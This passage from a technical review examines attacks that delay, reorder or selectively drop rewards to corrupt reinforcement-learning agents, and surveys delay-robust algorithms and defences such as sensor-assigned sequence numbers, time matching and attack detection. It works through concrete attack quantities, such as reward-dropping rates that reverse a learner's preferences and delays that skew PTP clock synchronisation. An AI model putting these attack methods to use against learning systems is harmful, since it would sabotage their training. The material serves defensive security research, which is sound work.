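The learned attacker must therefore have done something more damaging to hold the score near −20. It sees several actions before it chooses, so the proof for a constant lag doesn't apply to it. It could have timed its drops to favour bad actions, as in the table above. But the fixed delay did just as much harm without choosing when to drop rewards, so whatever ruined training under the fixed delay might also explain much of the shifting attack's success.

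### Which learners are less exposed

*Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) treats how a learner spreads credit over time as a prior belief about when rewards follow actions. The one-step update is the extreme case, because it pairs each action with a single reward. Learners that add up more rewards depend less on exact timing.

An $n$-step learner adds up $n$ rewards before it relies on its own estimates. With a lag of $k$, the sum for $a_t$ runs from $r_{t-k}$ to $r_{t-k+n-1}$, so it includes the action's own reward only if $n$ is greater than $k$. Four rewards would cover a lag of three steps but not eight.

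On the artificial tasks in *MDP Playground*, Rajan and colleagues found that Rainbow, which added up four rewards, was somewhat more robust to delays than DQN, which used one. This fits the argument, but Rainbow's other improvements could also have helped. A3C was less robust than either. It can add up many rewards, but the published settings appear to reduce it to one-step targets, so its poor result isn't evidence against longer sums.

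The simulated bodies tested by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues coped with delays of nearly 100 steps, perhaps because a body that is walking steadily now was probably walking steadily a little earlier, so its current state gives a good idea of the late reward. This would also fit the results for the humanoid, which is less stable and got worse quickly. Longer sums are also unlikely to explain the tolerance for delay, because although D4PG uses $n$-step returns, learners rarely add up close to 100 rewards.

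For REINFORCE, which uses every reward from $a_t$ onward, a constant lag of $k$ turns the sum into

$$\sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^j r_{t-k+j} = \left(r_{t-k} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t-1}\right) + \gamma^k G_t$$

The rewards in brackets came before the action, so they add noise but don't favour any action on average. The true return is still there, scaled down slightly, and this doesn't depend on what the state reveals. Without discounting, this holds even if the attacker varies the lag, as long as it drops no rewards. However, the learner loses any rewards still in the buffer when the game ends, which in Pong include the reward for the final point.

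A lead is worse for this kind of learner because the sum for $a_t$ becomes $G_{t+k}$, which leaves out the action's own reward.

Some learners ignore timing within an episode completely. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained agents by making random changes $\epsilon_i$ to the policy's parameters, playing an episode with each changed version and recording its total reward $F_i$. The update moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well:

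$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $n$ is the number of versions and $\sigma$ is the size of the changes. The researchers describe the method as invariant to delayed rewards. This follows directly from the formula, which contains only totals. The simpler version of REINFORCE, which multiplies every term by the return of the whole episode, has the same property if it doesn't discount.

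The next table applies these arguments to the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$. Each figure is how much, on average, choosing the good action changes the number the learner uses to judge that action.

| Learner | Correct pairing | Lag of one step | Lead of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step update | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted sum from the action onward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total of the episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |

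All the figures are derived. The last row assumes that the learner receives the action's own reward before the episode ends. A lead can arise only if the attacker drops something. If it drops that reward, the difference in the last row is also 0.

Selective dropping therefore threatens all three kinds of learner. Suppose one version of a Pong agent wins a game 21–10 and another loses 15–21, so their true totals are +11 and −6. If the attacker drops 11 of the winner's +1s and 10 of the loser's −1s, the totals become 0 and +4. Salimans and colleagues rank the totals before each update, so the losing version would rank higher.

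Using totals also takes more data, even when there is no attack. Salimans and colleagues needed three to ten times as much data to match A3C on most Atari games. This may be acceptable for a simulated game, since they could play many episodes in parallel, but a car on a test track would have to drive several times as far.

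## Learners designed for late or unlabelled rewards

A developer could use a learner designed for late rewards instead of relying on an ordinary one to tolerate them. How well this works depends mainly on whether the delay is what Liotet calls labelled or anonymous. Under a labelled delay, each reward comes with enough information to identify the transition that produced it, whereas under an anonymous delay the learner receives only a number and has to work out where it came from.

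A learner can easily handle late rewards that are labelled with the step they belong to. If the +1 from step 60 of a Pong game arrives at step 63 with the label "60", the learner attaches it to transition 60, which it has held back. It then saves that transition in its replay memory. A DQN learner samples this memory at random, so a transition that enters a few steps late hardly matters. Labelled delays therefore mainly slow learning and barely affect the final policy. The time stamps that an order check needs could serve as labels if the learner also used them to match rewards to transitions.

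Anonymous rewards are much harder to learn from. The learner can try to infer the delay, or choose its actions so that the exact source of each reward matters less.

### One Q-function for each possible delay

Campbell, Givigi and Schwartz (2016), in *Multiple Model Q-Learning for Stochastic Asynchronous Rewards*, tried to infer the delay. They assumed that delays are random and follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random whole numbers such as the number of calls arriving in a minute. The learner doesn't know the average delay in advance. In Liotet's description, the method has three steps:

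1. The learner lists several candidate values for the average delay and keeps a separate Q-function for each.
2. When a reward arrives, it updates every Q-function as if that function's candidate value were correct.
3. To choose an action, it finds the Q-function with the highest value in the current state and takes the action which that function rates best.

If the +1 from step 60 arrives at step 63, then, randomness aside, the Q-function for zero delay gives credit to the action at step 63, while the one for a three-step delay gives it to the action at step 60. The earlier two-state example suggests why the learner should trust the Q-function with the highest value. With a one-step lag and random play, a Q-function that credits the wrong actions values both actions at 5, while one that allows for the lag values them at 10 and 9.

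Campbell and his co-authors first presented the method at a conference in 2014. It improved on standard Q-learning in simulations, according to the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society's *2014 Best oral presentation and paper*. In his master's thesis, *Multiple Model Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Poissonian Time Delays*, Campbell also proved that the algorithm converges and tested it in a grid world, a robot simulator and a small real robot. It outperformed standard Q-learning in all three when delays varied, but the comparison isn't very demanding because standard Q-learning makes no allowance for delay.

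Liotet knew of no reinforcement learning research on anonymous delays with ordinary step-by-step rewards. Campbell's method seems to come close, since it guesses the average delay, which a learner that could read labels would not need to do.

The method also accepts rewards that arrive out of order, which the order check would discard. If the environment produces one reward per step and delays are Poisson-distributed with a mean of three steps, the check would discard about a third of all rewards even without an attacker.

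Multiple-model Q-learning might well defeat the fixed-delay attack, which ruined training in Pong. Although the method assumes Poisson delays rather than constant ones, a Q-function that looks back about eight steps would credit most rewards to roughly the right action. But the shifting attacker can change the lag by pausing or dropping rewards, so no single Q-function stays correct for long. It can also read the learner's memory to see which Q-function the agent is relying on, and change the lag accordingly. The Poisson assumption doesn't allow for delays chosen in response to the learner.

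### Repeating one choice in long blocks

The other approach is easiest to explain with a multi-armed bandit problem, which has no states. A learner repeatedly chooses from the same $K$ options, or arms, each with its own average reward. For example, a website might recommend one of ten articles to each visitor.

Researchers usually measure performance by regret, the reward the learner gives up by not always choosing the best arm. Over $T$ rounds it is

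$$\mathcal{R}_T = T\mu^{*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{J_t}$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{J_t}$ is the average reward of the arm chosen in round $t$. If the best arm pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.5, choosing the worse one 1,000 times adds 100 to the regret. A learner is succeeding if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, because its average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

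Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied a learner that sees only the total of all the rewards that happen to arrive in each round. Their algorithm works in phases:

1. The learner plays each remaining arm many times in a row.
2. It averages the rewards that arrive during an arm's turns, as if they all came from that arm.
3. It eliminates any arm whose average falls below the best one by more than a set tolerance.
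4. It halves the tolerance.
5. It plays one of the surviving arms for a while and ignores the rewards that arrive, then starts a new phase.

Within a block, it doesn't matter which play a reward came from, because every play used the same arm. Errors come only from rewards that arrive in a later block than the play that earned them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no delay exceeds $d$ rounds, late arrivals from earlier blocks add at most $d$ to a block's total, and rewards that arrive after the block ends remove at most $d$. With $d = 8$ and a block of 800 plays, the block's average reward is wrong by at most 0.01.

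Without the period in step 5, some rewards from one phase would arrive during the next and distort its averages. Those rewards also help determine which arms survive, so the distortion would be related to that selection. Pike-Burke and colleagues suspect that the learner could do without this period in practice.

When the learner knows the average delay $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ and an upper limit on the delay that isn't too large, its regret is of order

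$$\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

The second term doesn't grow with the number of rounds. An earlier algorithm for labelled rewards had almost the same guarantee, so losing the labels need not weaken the guarantee much. In simulations with two arms with rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, the new algorithm's regret settled at a constant multiple of the earlier one's. That multiple could be large. In one test with highly variable delays averaging 50 rounds, a version of the new algorithm took about 250,000 rounds to eliminate the worse arm.

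Pike-Burke and colleagues assume that delays are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but no intelligent attacker would choose delays that way. The simple argument about the edges of a block requires only a limit on the delay. A learner based on that argument should therefore withstand an attacker who reorders rewards and adapts to the learner's actions, as long as every reward arrives within δ steps.

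An attacker who drops rewards can still defeat this learner, which adds up whatever arrives and so treats a missing reward as a 0. Suppose a good arm gives a reward of 1 on 60 per cent of plays and a bad one on 40 per cent. If the attacker drops 21 of the good arm's 1s in every 100 plays, the good arm's average falls to 0.39 and the learner prefers the bad one. Longer blocks don't help, because the attacker can keep dropping rewards at the same rate. The shifting attacker that Sarkar and colleagues define can do this, because it can skip ahead to any newer reward in its buffer and drop the ones before it.

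### Random endings and a hostile environment

In *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021) replaced random delays with delays chosen by an adversary. Their learner tries to minimise losses instead of maximising rewards. The adversary sets every arm's loss in every round and can split each loss into pieces that arrive over up to $d+1$ rounds. The learner sees only the total that arrives in each round.

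The learner also plays in blocks, but each lasts at least $2d+1$ rounds and ends at a random time. When $d = 8$, a block lasts at least 17 rounds. Losses from the previous arm may still arrive in the first eight rounds, so the learner uses only the final nine. It divides their total loss by 17 and passes the result to a standard bandit algorithm, which chooses the arm for the next block.

The random endings matter because the learner incurs losses in the opening rounds of a block but doesn't learn from them, so an adversary who knew the schedule could put high losses there. The learner flips a biased coin each round to help decide when a block ends, which prevents an adversary who made all its choices beforehand from targeting those rounds.

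Here the missing labels do have a price. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is

$$\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$$

compared with $\sqrt{(d+K)T}$ for labelled delays. For ten arms and a delay of eight, the first is about 2.2 times the second. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better, so against this kind of adversary anonymous delays really are harder than labelled ones.

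The shifting attacker doesn't make its choices beforehand. It can read the learner's memory and see when a block began. If the coin flips come from an ordinary software random number generator, it may also be able to predict when the block will end. A hardware source of randomness would hide future flips, because the learner can wait to flip each coin until it needs it. But the attacker could still react to everything that had already happened, which the guarantee doesn't allow for.

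### From one choice to many states

A Pong player can't use blocks this way, because it can't stay in one state while it tries an action 800 times. Mondal and Aggarwal (2023) found a partial solution in *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward*. Their learner can tell which state a reward came from, but not which action earned it. They give the example of a shopping website that records how much a customer spends in each product category without knowing which list of advertisements prompted the spending.

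Their algorithm, DUCRL2, works in periods called epochs:

1. The learner estimates rewards and transition probabilities from its past experience, with a margin of error for each.
2. It chooses a policy that would be nearly the best possible if the truth were as favourable as those margins allow. This encourages it to try actions it knows little about.
3. It follows that policy without changing it, so it always takes the same action in a given state.
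4. It starts a new epoch when it has used some state–action pair as often in the current epoch as in all earlier ones combined.

Because each state has only one action per epoch, the learner can assign all of a state's rewards to that action. As with blocks, the errors come from the edges. Let $d$ be an upper limit on the total reward that can spill over from one epoch into later ones. If the learner visits a state 500 times in an epoch and $d = 8$, that state's average reward for the epoch is wrong by at most 0.016. The learner widens its margin of error to allow for this:

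$$\left|\tilde r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{7\log(2SAt/p)}{2N(s,a)}} + \frac{d\,E(s,a)}{N(s,a)}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $\tilde r$ is any value the learner still considers possible, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $t$ is the current step and $p$ is the allowed probability of failure. $N(s,a)$ counts how often the learner has used the state-action pair $(s,a)$, and $E(s,a)$ counts the epochs in which it did so. The first term accounts for ordinary random variation and the second for late rewards. Since the number of epochs grows only logarithmically, the second term becomes small for pairs that the learner uses often.

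For a problem with states, regret compares the learner's total reward with what the best policy would earn on average over the same number of steps. Mondal and Aggarwal proved that, with probability at least $1-p$, it is at most

$$34DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/p)} + 2d(SA)^3\left[\log_2\frac{8T}{SA}\right]^2$$

The diameter $D$ is the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states furthest apart, using the best route. The first term grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate. Delay affects only the second term, which grows much more slowly.

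These rates are reassuring, but the constants are large. In the two-state example, with $d = 1$ and $p = 0.01$, the formula limits the average regret after a million steps to about 0.47 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that chooses at random. After 100 million steps the limit falls to about 0.05. The algorithm may learn much faster than its worst-case guarantee, but Mondal and Aggarwal's results are theoretical, so they don't show whether it does. The method also keeps separate counts for every state, which would be impossible with raw Pong screens.

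If the rewards are fully anonymous, the learner sees only one total for all the states it visits, so fixing one action per state no longer isolates the reward for each state-action pair. In principle, the learner could treat each complete policy as one arm of a bandit and play it for a long block, but eight states and eight actions give $8^8$, or about 17 million, policies. Mondal and Aggarwal leave full anonymity as an open problem.

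DUCRL2 has much the same strengths and weaknesses against the shifting attacker as playing in blocks. A limit on the delay limits how much reward can spill over, even if the attacker adapts. However, a dropped reward never arrives, so the total missing reward can grow without limit. The learner also needs $d$ as an input. Too large a value weakens the guarantee, and with too small a value the proof no longer shows that regret grows more slowly than $T$.

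### When the delay depends on the reward

Pike-Burke and colleagues assume that a reward's delay is unrelated to its size, which is often unrealistic. A website can record a click on an advertisement immediately, but it must wait until a visitor leaves to record that they didn't click. An average reward calculated too early will therefore be too high.

Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, analysed this problem for rewards labelled with the arm that earned them. They first considered delays unrelated to the rewards, and allowed some rewards never to arrive. If each reward arrives immediately with probability $q$ and otherwise disappears, their regret bound is about $1/q$ times the ordinary one, so losing half of the rewards at random would only double it.

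The random version of the shifting attack is similar, because the number of rewards it drops doesn't depend on their values. A learner with reliable labels should handle it reasonably well.

When delays depend on rewards, the average of the rewards that have arrived can be misleading, and it may be too high for one arm and too low for another. Lancewicki and colleagues respond by widening the margin of error around each average. One way to see how this helps is to count every missing reward first as 0 and then as 1. In the earlier example of selective dropping, the attacker reversed the learner's preference by hiding a quarter of the rewards:

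| Action | True average | Average of rewards received | If every missing reward were 0 | If every missing reward were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Bad | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The two ranges overlap, so a cautious learner would not eliminate either action. This avoids a wrong conclusion, but the learner still can't tell which action is better. With ordinary delays, the missing rewards eventually arrive and the ranges narrow. If the attacker has dropped those rewards, the learner may never decide.

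The regret bound holds only if few rewards go missing. Its delay term is the time by which a share $1 - \Delta/4$ of the rewards has arrived, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. For a gap of 0.2, that share is 95 per cent, so if an attacker permanently drops more than 5 per cent of the rewards, the required share never arrives and the guarantee fails. Lancewicki and colleagues also assume that each arm's rewards and delays come from a fixed joint distribution, but the shifting attacker can change its strategy as the learner improves.

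### Delays chosen by an adversary

Two results from 2026 allow an adversary to choose the delays. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) studies bandits in which each action has $n$ features and its average cost is a linear function of them. Each cost arrives labelled with the round that produced it. The adversary can choose delays based on what has happened so far, but a cost's delay can't depend on its value.

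Apart from constants, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{nT\log(KT)} + \sigma_{\max}\log\sigma_{\max}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest number of costs that are outstanding at any one time. If one cost falls due per round and the adversary can delay each by at most eight rounds, only about eight are ever outstanding, so the price of the delay is very small. But a dropped cost stays outstanding permanently. An attacker who dropped a quarter of the costs over a million rounds would raise $\sigma_{\max}$ to about 250,000.

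An attacker who merely slows down the reward program roughly satisfies the restriction on what the adversary knows, but one who holds back finished rewards can see their values first. This difference matters in linear bandits. Schlisselberg and colleagues proved that when random delays depend on the loss, the extra regret from delay must grow with $\sqrt{n}$, even without an adversary choosing the delays.

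Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, covered problems with many states. An adversary chooses the costs for each episode before training begins, and the learner may receive an episode's costs many episodes late, without knowing in advance how late they will be. It still learns which state and action each cost belongs to. For $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, and ignoring logarithms, the regret is of order

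$$H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAN} + H^3\sqrt{W}$$

where $W$ is the sum of the delays of all the episodes. This is the first bound to grow at the best possible rate in the numbers of states, actions and episodes and in the total delay.

Kulkarni and colleagues reached this result by delaying feedback on purpose. To evaluate an earlier policy, the learner estimates how often that policy visits each state. It uses later episodes for this, randomly rejecting some so that the rest are statistically equivalent to episodes under the earlier policy. Meanwhile, it keeps improving its current policy and treats the evaluation of the earlier one as delayed feedback. The deliberate delay doesn't increase the order of the regret, which supports the view that delay is a minor problem when labels are reliable.

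If every episode's costs arrived eight episodes late, $W$ would be $8N$ and its square root about $2.8\sqrt{N}$. Now suppose the attacker permanently withholds the costs of a quarter of the episodes. Even if we treat those costs as arriving at the end of training, they would wait $N/2$ episodes on average, so $W$ would be about $N^2/8$ and its square root about $0.35N$. The bound would then grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so it would no longer show that the learner improves.

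### What the shifting attacker breaks

The next table lists what each guarantee requires. The shifting attacker chooses delays as it goes along, after looking at the rewards, and drops some rewards. The learners it attacked in the experiments did not use labels.

| Method | Labels | Fixed delay distribution | Limits on the adversary's choices | Missing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-model Q-learning (Campbell and colleagues) | Not needed | Needed (Poisson) | No adversary | Not covered |
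| Long blocks (Pike-Burke and colleagues) | Not needed | Needed, but the simplest argument requires only a maximum delay | No adversary | Not covered |
| Blocks with random endings (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues) | Not needed | Not needed | Costs and delays chosen in advance | Not covered |
| DUCRL2 (Mondal and Aggarwal) | State | Needed, but the argument about spillover requires only a limit | No adversary | Not covered |
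| Wider margins of error (Lancewicki and colleagues) | Action | Needed, jointly with rewards | No adversary | A small share, depending on the gap between arms |
| Linear bandits (Schlisselberg and colleagues) | Round | Not needed | Delay can't depend on the cost | Each one adds to the regret bound |
| Many states (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Episode, state and action | Not needed | Costs chosen in advance | Permanent losses make the bound useless |

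The attacker breaks at least one condition in every row. Dropping rewards is its most useful power, because none of the methods can tolerate much selective dropping. Strategic delays are less of a problem, because several of the arguments still hold when an attacker adapts its delays, provided that every reward arrives without a long delay.

None of these guarantees applies to a neural network learning Pong, so an engineer would probably gain more from labels than from a specialised algorithm. If every reward had a reliable label, an ordinary DQN learner could match each reward to its transition and skip any transition whose reward never came. Neither the fixed delay nor the shifting attack's changing lags and leads could then corrupt the matching. The attacker could still drop rewards selectively, but by the earlier estimate this would weaken a Pong agent's incentive to win points without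 reversing it.

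## Stronger checks that tie each reward to its action

A label on each reward protects the learner only if the attacker can't separate the label from the reward and the learner has a sensible rule for rewards that never arrive. A developer can enforce any one of these properties of a reward stream without the others: order, completeness, punctuality, pairing with actions, and value.

| Property | How the learner can enforce it | What this stops | What remains |
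|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Reject any reward older than the last one it accepted | Shuffling | Fixed delays, shifts and drops |
| Completeness | Require consecutive numbers and accept only the next one | Unnoticed drops | Delays |
| Deadline | Reject any reward that arrives too long after its step | Long delays | Short delays and drops |
| Pairing | Use each reward only with the transition on its label | Lags and leads | Selective dropping |
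| Value | Verify a signature or check that the number is in the normal range | Forged or extreme numbers | All timing attacks |

Some of these checks give the attacker new options. An attacker who can only slow down the reward program normally can't drop a reward. But if a check makes the learner discard late rewards, the attacker can remove a reward by delaying it just past the deadline.

### Consecutive numbers

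Suppose that every step has a number and every reward carries the number of its step. The learner keeps its transitions in a queue and pairs rewards with them in sequence. It waits for reward 0, then accepts only reward 1, and so on. If $\tau(k)$ is the step that produced the reward paired with transition $k$, the order check requires only that $\tau$ increase. Consecutive numbering requires

$$\tau(0) = 0, \qquad \tau(k+1) = \tau(k) + 1$$

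and therefore $\tau(k) = k$ for every reward the learner accepts. However cleverly the attacker chooses its delays, it can't move a reward to another transition.

In the earlier example with eight actions, the attacker dropped the first two rewards and published the other six, which reversed which actions the learner rated as good and bad. If the rewards were numbered consecutively, the learner would receive reward 3 while waiting for reward 1, and would make no update. The attacker could then only release reward 1 or keep training stalled.

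The learner must both pair rewards with actions in sequence and check for gaps in the reward numbers. Checking the numbers doesn't help if the learner pairs each reward with an action on arrival, because rewards delayed by a fixed eight steps still arrive with consecutive numbers. If the learner pairs in sequence but doesn't check for gaps, it is vulnerable to the shifting attack.

Sarkar and colleagues tested only the order check, so no experiment confirms that numbering would protect a Pong agent. The argument for numbering is short enough that a failed test would probably mean a programming error. It assumes that the attacker can't change the numbers, which fits their threat model because the attacker can't write to memory.

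An attacker who can read the Q-network could still do harm by waiting until the agent is playing unusually badly and then stopping the rewards for good. The developer would see the count of accepted rewards stop rising, and could go back to an earlier version of the agent that had tested well. The reward numbering should also continue from one game to the next. If it restarted with each game, the attacker could hold back the rewards from an abandoned game and pass them off as rewards from the next.

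Ordinary faults cause more trouble. If a network loses 5 per cent of messages, a strict learner will find a reward missing about once in every 20. The reward program should keep copies and resend them on request. If losses are independent, the chance that five attempts in a row all fail is about three in ten million.

Where resending is impossible, the learner has to skip some transitions, which makes selective dropping possible again. A limit on skipping can contain the damage. Take the earlier example in which the good action pays 1 on 60 per cent of tries and the bad one on 40 per cent. If the attacker drops a share $f$ of each action's rewards, the worst averages it can produce are

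$$\text{good: } \frac{0.6 - f}{1 - f}, \qquad \text{bad: } \frac{0.4}{1 - f}$$

The bad action looks better only if $f$ is greater than 0.2, which is the gap between the two true averages. A learner that stopped training when 10 per cent of an action's rewards were missing would be safe here, apart from ordinary random variation. If the gap were 0.02, the learner could tolerate a loss of only 2 per cent. The learner must also count missing rewards separately for every action in every state, or at least for groups of similar states, because a single overall limit would let the attacker drop every reward for one rare action.

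### Why the label must come from the sensor

Suppose a car's camera takes a picture at step 60, and the reward program uses it to calculate the car's distance from the centre of the lane. If an attacker delays the program until step 63, and the program stamps the reward with the time of the calculation, a learner that matches rewards to actions by time stamp will give the reward to the wrong action. A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because the program did calculate the reward at step 63.

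Numbers that the reward program assigns have the same weakness. Suppose the program numbers its results in order, and the attacker removes one picture before it reaches the program. The next picture's reward gets the missing number, so the learner detects no gap and assigns every later reward to a transition one step too early. The camera has to number the pictures instead, and the reward program has to copy each picture's number onto its result. Sarkar and colleagues do time-stamp incoming sensor data, but their check uses the time stamp only to compare one reward with the next.

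A label can be off by one step even when nobody has tampered with it. The reward for an action often depends on the action's result, which appears in the next picture. A reward calculated from picture 61 then belongs to the transition from picture 60 to picture 61. If a developer attaches it to the transition that begins with picture 61, the reward lags by one step, which was enough to prevent all learning in the two-state example.

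A reward that combines several sensors needs a label for each one. The lane-keeping reward, for example, may use satellite positioning and motion sensors as well as the camera. An attacker could delay only the satellite reading, making the program combine a new picture with an old position, and the picture's number would still look correct. The reward should carry the time of every reading used to compute it, so that the learner can reject any combination whose readings are too far apart in time.

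### Matching, recalculating and hardware support

Robot developers can get much of the stronger check from existing software. ROS's TimeSynchronizer filter, which matches messages by time stamp, works in Python, but the filter that enforces order does not. The stronger check is therefore easier to install than the order check when the learner is written in Python.

ROS offers exact and approximate matching. Exact matching passes messages on only when one has arrived on every channel with the same time stamp. According to ROS 2's *Time Synchronizer (C++)*, the filter does nothing if the stamps differ slightly. This is inconvenient but safe, because training stops instead of continuing with wrong pairs. The filter also produces no output for a transition whose reward never arrived, so the developer has to count those transitions separately to notice selective dropping.

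Approximate matching needs more care. One policy accepts stamps that differ by less than a set tolerance. If the agent takes a step every 20 milliseconds, a tolerance of 50 milliseconds would let a reward match transitions two steps away. Keeping the tolerance below half a step ensures that a reward can match only one transition. Another policy uses an adaptive algorithm to find the best matches. Its Python version rejects messages without a time stamp by default, but a developer can set it to substitute the current time. A late reward would then be stamped with its arrival time, which is the error that matching is meant to prevent.

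A different solution is to send no reward messages. The learner stores the observations and calculates the reward from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ when it saves the transition. The attacker then has no separate reward to delay, but could still slow down the learner, which stalls training, or delay the observations, which is a different attack whose defence needs its own labels. Calculating the reward this way works only if the stored observations contain everything the reward depends on. For example, a Pong picture cropped to the playing area may not show who won the point.

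If the calculation is too slow to do at every step, the learner could check a random sample of saved transitions later. Suppose the attacker moves every point in Pong to the wrong transition and points are 60 steps apart. Each move changes two rewards out of 60, so a sample of 100 would include at least one wrong reward about 97 per cent of the time. Checking only the transitions with a nonzero reward would be quicker but would miss points the attacker had deleted.

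Sarkar and colleagues conclude that a defence often has to involve hardware that keeps states and rewards synchronised, though they leave open whether learners with weaker timing requirements could avoid this. Hardware may be less necessary than they suggest against the attacker they consider, because software can copy a number from a picture to a reward and this attacker can't alter the number. Hardware is more useful for assigning the numbers. If a camera driver assigns them and the attacker controls when the driver runs, the driver may miss a picture and give its number to the next. A camera that numbers its own pictures avoids this. Hardware would also help against an attacker who can write to memory, for example if it signed each number before the number reached the main computer.

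### When the clocks disagree

Matching rewards to actions by time also requires synchronized clocks. This is easy on a single computer, but the reward may come from another one, such as a trackside system that measures a car's position. Networked computers usually synchronize their clocks by exchanging messages, and an attacker can delay those too.

Annessi, Fabini and colleagues (2018), in *Encryption is Futile*, explain how this works in the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), a widely used standard. A reference clock sends a message at time $t_1$, which a second clock receives at $t_2$. The second clock replies at $t_3$, and the reference clock receives the reply at $t_4$. Each computer reads its own clock. The second one then estimates how far ahead it is:

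$$\text{offset} = \frac{(t_2 - t_1) - (t_4 - t_3)}{2}$$

The formula is correct only if both messages take equally long. In Annessi and colleagues' example, the second clock is 10 units ahead and each message takes 2 units, so the formula gives $(12 + 8)/2 = 10$. If an attacker makes the reply take 8 units, it gives $(12 + 2)/2 = 7$. The second clock then corrects itself by 7 units and stays 3 units ahead. This error is half the difference between the two delays.

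An extra delay of 120 milliseconds on the reply would leave the learner's clock 60 milliseconds ahead of the trackside clock. If the learner took 20-millisecond steps and matched rewards to transitions by the nearest time stamp, it would credit each reward to a transition three steps too early. Delaying the first message instead would make the learner's clock lag. The attacker could therefore shift every reward in either direction without dropping or delaying any of them.

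Encryption and signatures don't stop an attacker from delaying messages. Annessi and colleagues point out that a valid signature confirms the sending time in a message but not how long the message took to arrive. They could also identify PTP messages in encrypted traffic by message length, timing and direction. Averaging many measurements fails if the attack lasts longer than the averaging period, and a search for sudden jumps misses a delay that the attacker adds gradually.

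*Security Requirements of Time Protocols in Packet Switched Networks* (Mizrahi, 2014), an informational document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, makes a similar distinction. Encryption and authentication stop most attackers who don't have the keys, but such an attacker can still set a false time by delaying messages. The usual defence is to compare several reference clocks or network routes and ignore any that disagree with the rest, though Mizrahi notes that some networks can't provide the spare routes. The document also requires protection against replayed messages, which typically relies on increasing sequence numbers and, like the order check, doesn't prevent delays.

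Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, worked out when two clocks can detect such an attack. If messages travel only one way, they can't, because a delayed message looks exactly like a message received by a clock with a different setting. With messages in both directions, synchronisation within an error limit $L$ requires three conditions:

1. Both sides send signals that an attacker can't predict, so it can't send a convincing copy early.
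2. The attacker has no route that is faster than the normal one by more than $L$.
3. The reference side knows in advance how long the round trip should take and can measure it to within $L$.

Together these conditions prevent an attacker from hiding a delay in one direction by speeding up the message in the other. Narula and Humphreys proved that stricter versions of the same conditions are also sufficient, provided that the attacker can't break the cryptography or send signals faster than light. Standard PTP doesn't meet them because it uses the measured round-trip time to estimate the delay instead of comparing it with a known value.

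Annessi and colleagues doubt that power grids can get the timing accuracy they need, 1 to 100 microseconds, over networks the operator doesn't trust. A learner can tolerate much larger errors. With 20-millisecond steps, an error below 10 milliseconds still leaves each reward closest to its own transition, so known limits on network delay might be enough. The time that messages spend inside a busy computer would be harder to bound, and an attacker who controls the scheduler can change it.

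Consecutive numbers avoid the problem because they don't depend on a clock. The learner can enforce a deadline by counting its own steps until the matching number arrives. But if the two computers number their observations separately, they still have to agree on which numbers refer to the same moment.

### Detecting an attack without labels

A learner whose rewards have no labels might still notice that its experience doesn't fit what it has learned. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a test of this kind. The attacker in the paper first watches the system to learn how it behaves, then feeds the agent false states while steering the real system elsewhere.

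The agent already has an estimated Q-function $\hat Q$. After each step it calculates

$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state it sees. This is the same gap that Q-learning tries to shrink. The agent averages $d$ separately for each state and action. If its estimates are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ and there is no attack, every average eventually falls within $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of zero. The agent raises an alarm if one falls outside that range.

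During an attack, the averages also reflect the attacker's mistakes about how the system behaves. Let $\Phi_{\min}$ be the smallest effect of those mistakes on the expected reward and future value, over all states and actions. Rani and Franceschetti proved that their test reliably detects attacks without false alarms if and only if

$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker's smallest mistake must be worth more than 0.38. In effect, the agent must know the system better than the attacker does. If the attacker is active only a tenth of the time, the smallest mistake must be ten times as large.

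They also compared how long the agent and the attacker each have to learn. The agent's training time must grow in proportion to the time the attacker has spent watching, and no detection method can improve on this. For their own test, the required time also grows with $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 9 at $\gamma = 0.4$, the value in their experiments, but about 4 million at $\gamma = 0.99$. The experiments used a random walk over 11 positions, with 1,000 trials for each combination of training times. The boundary between success and failure was roughly a straight line, as the theory predicts.

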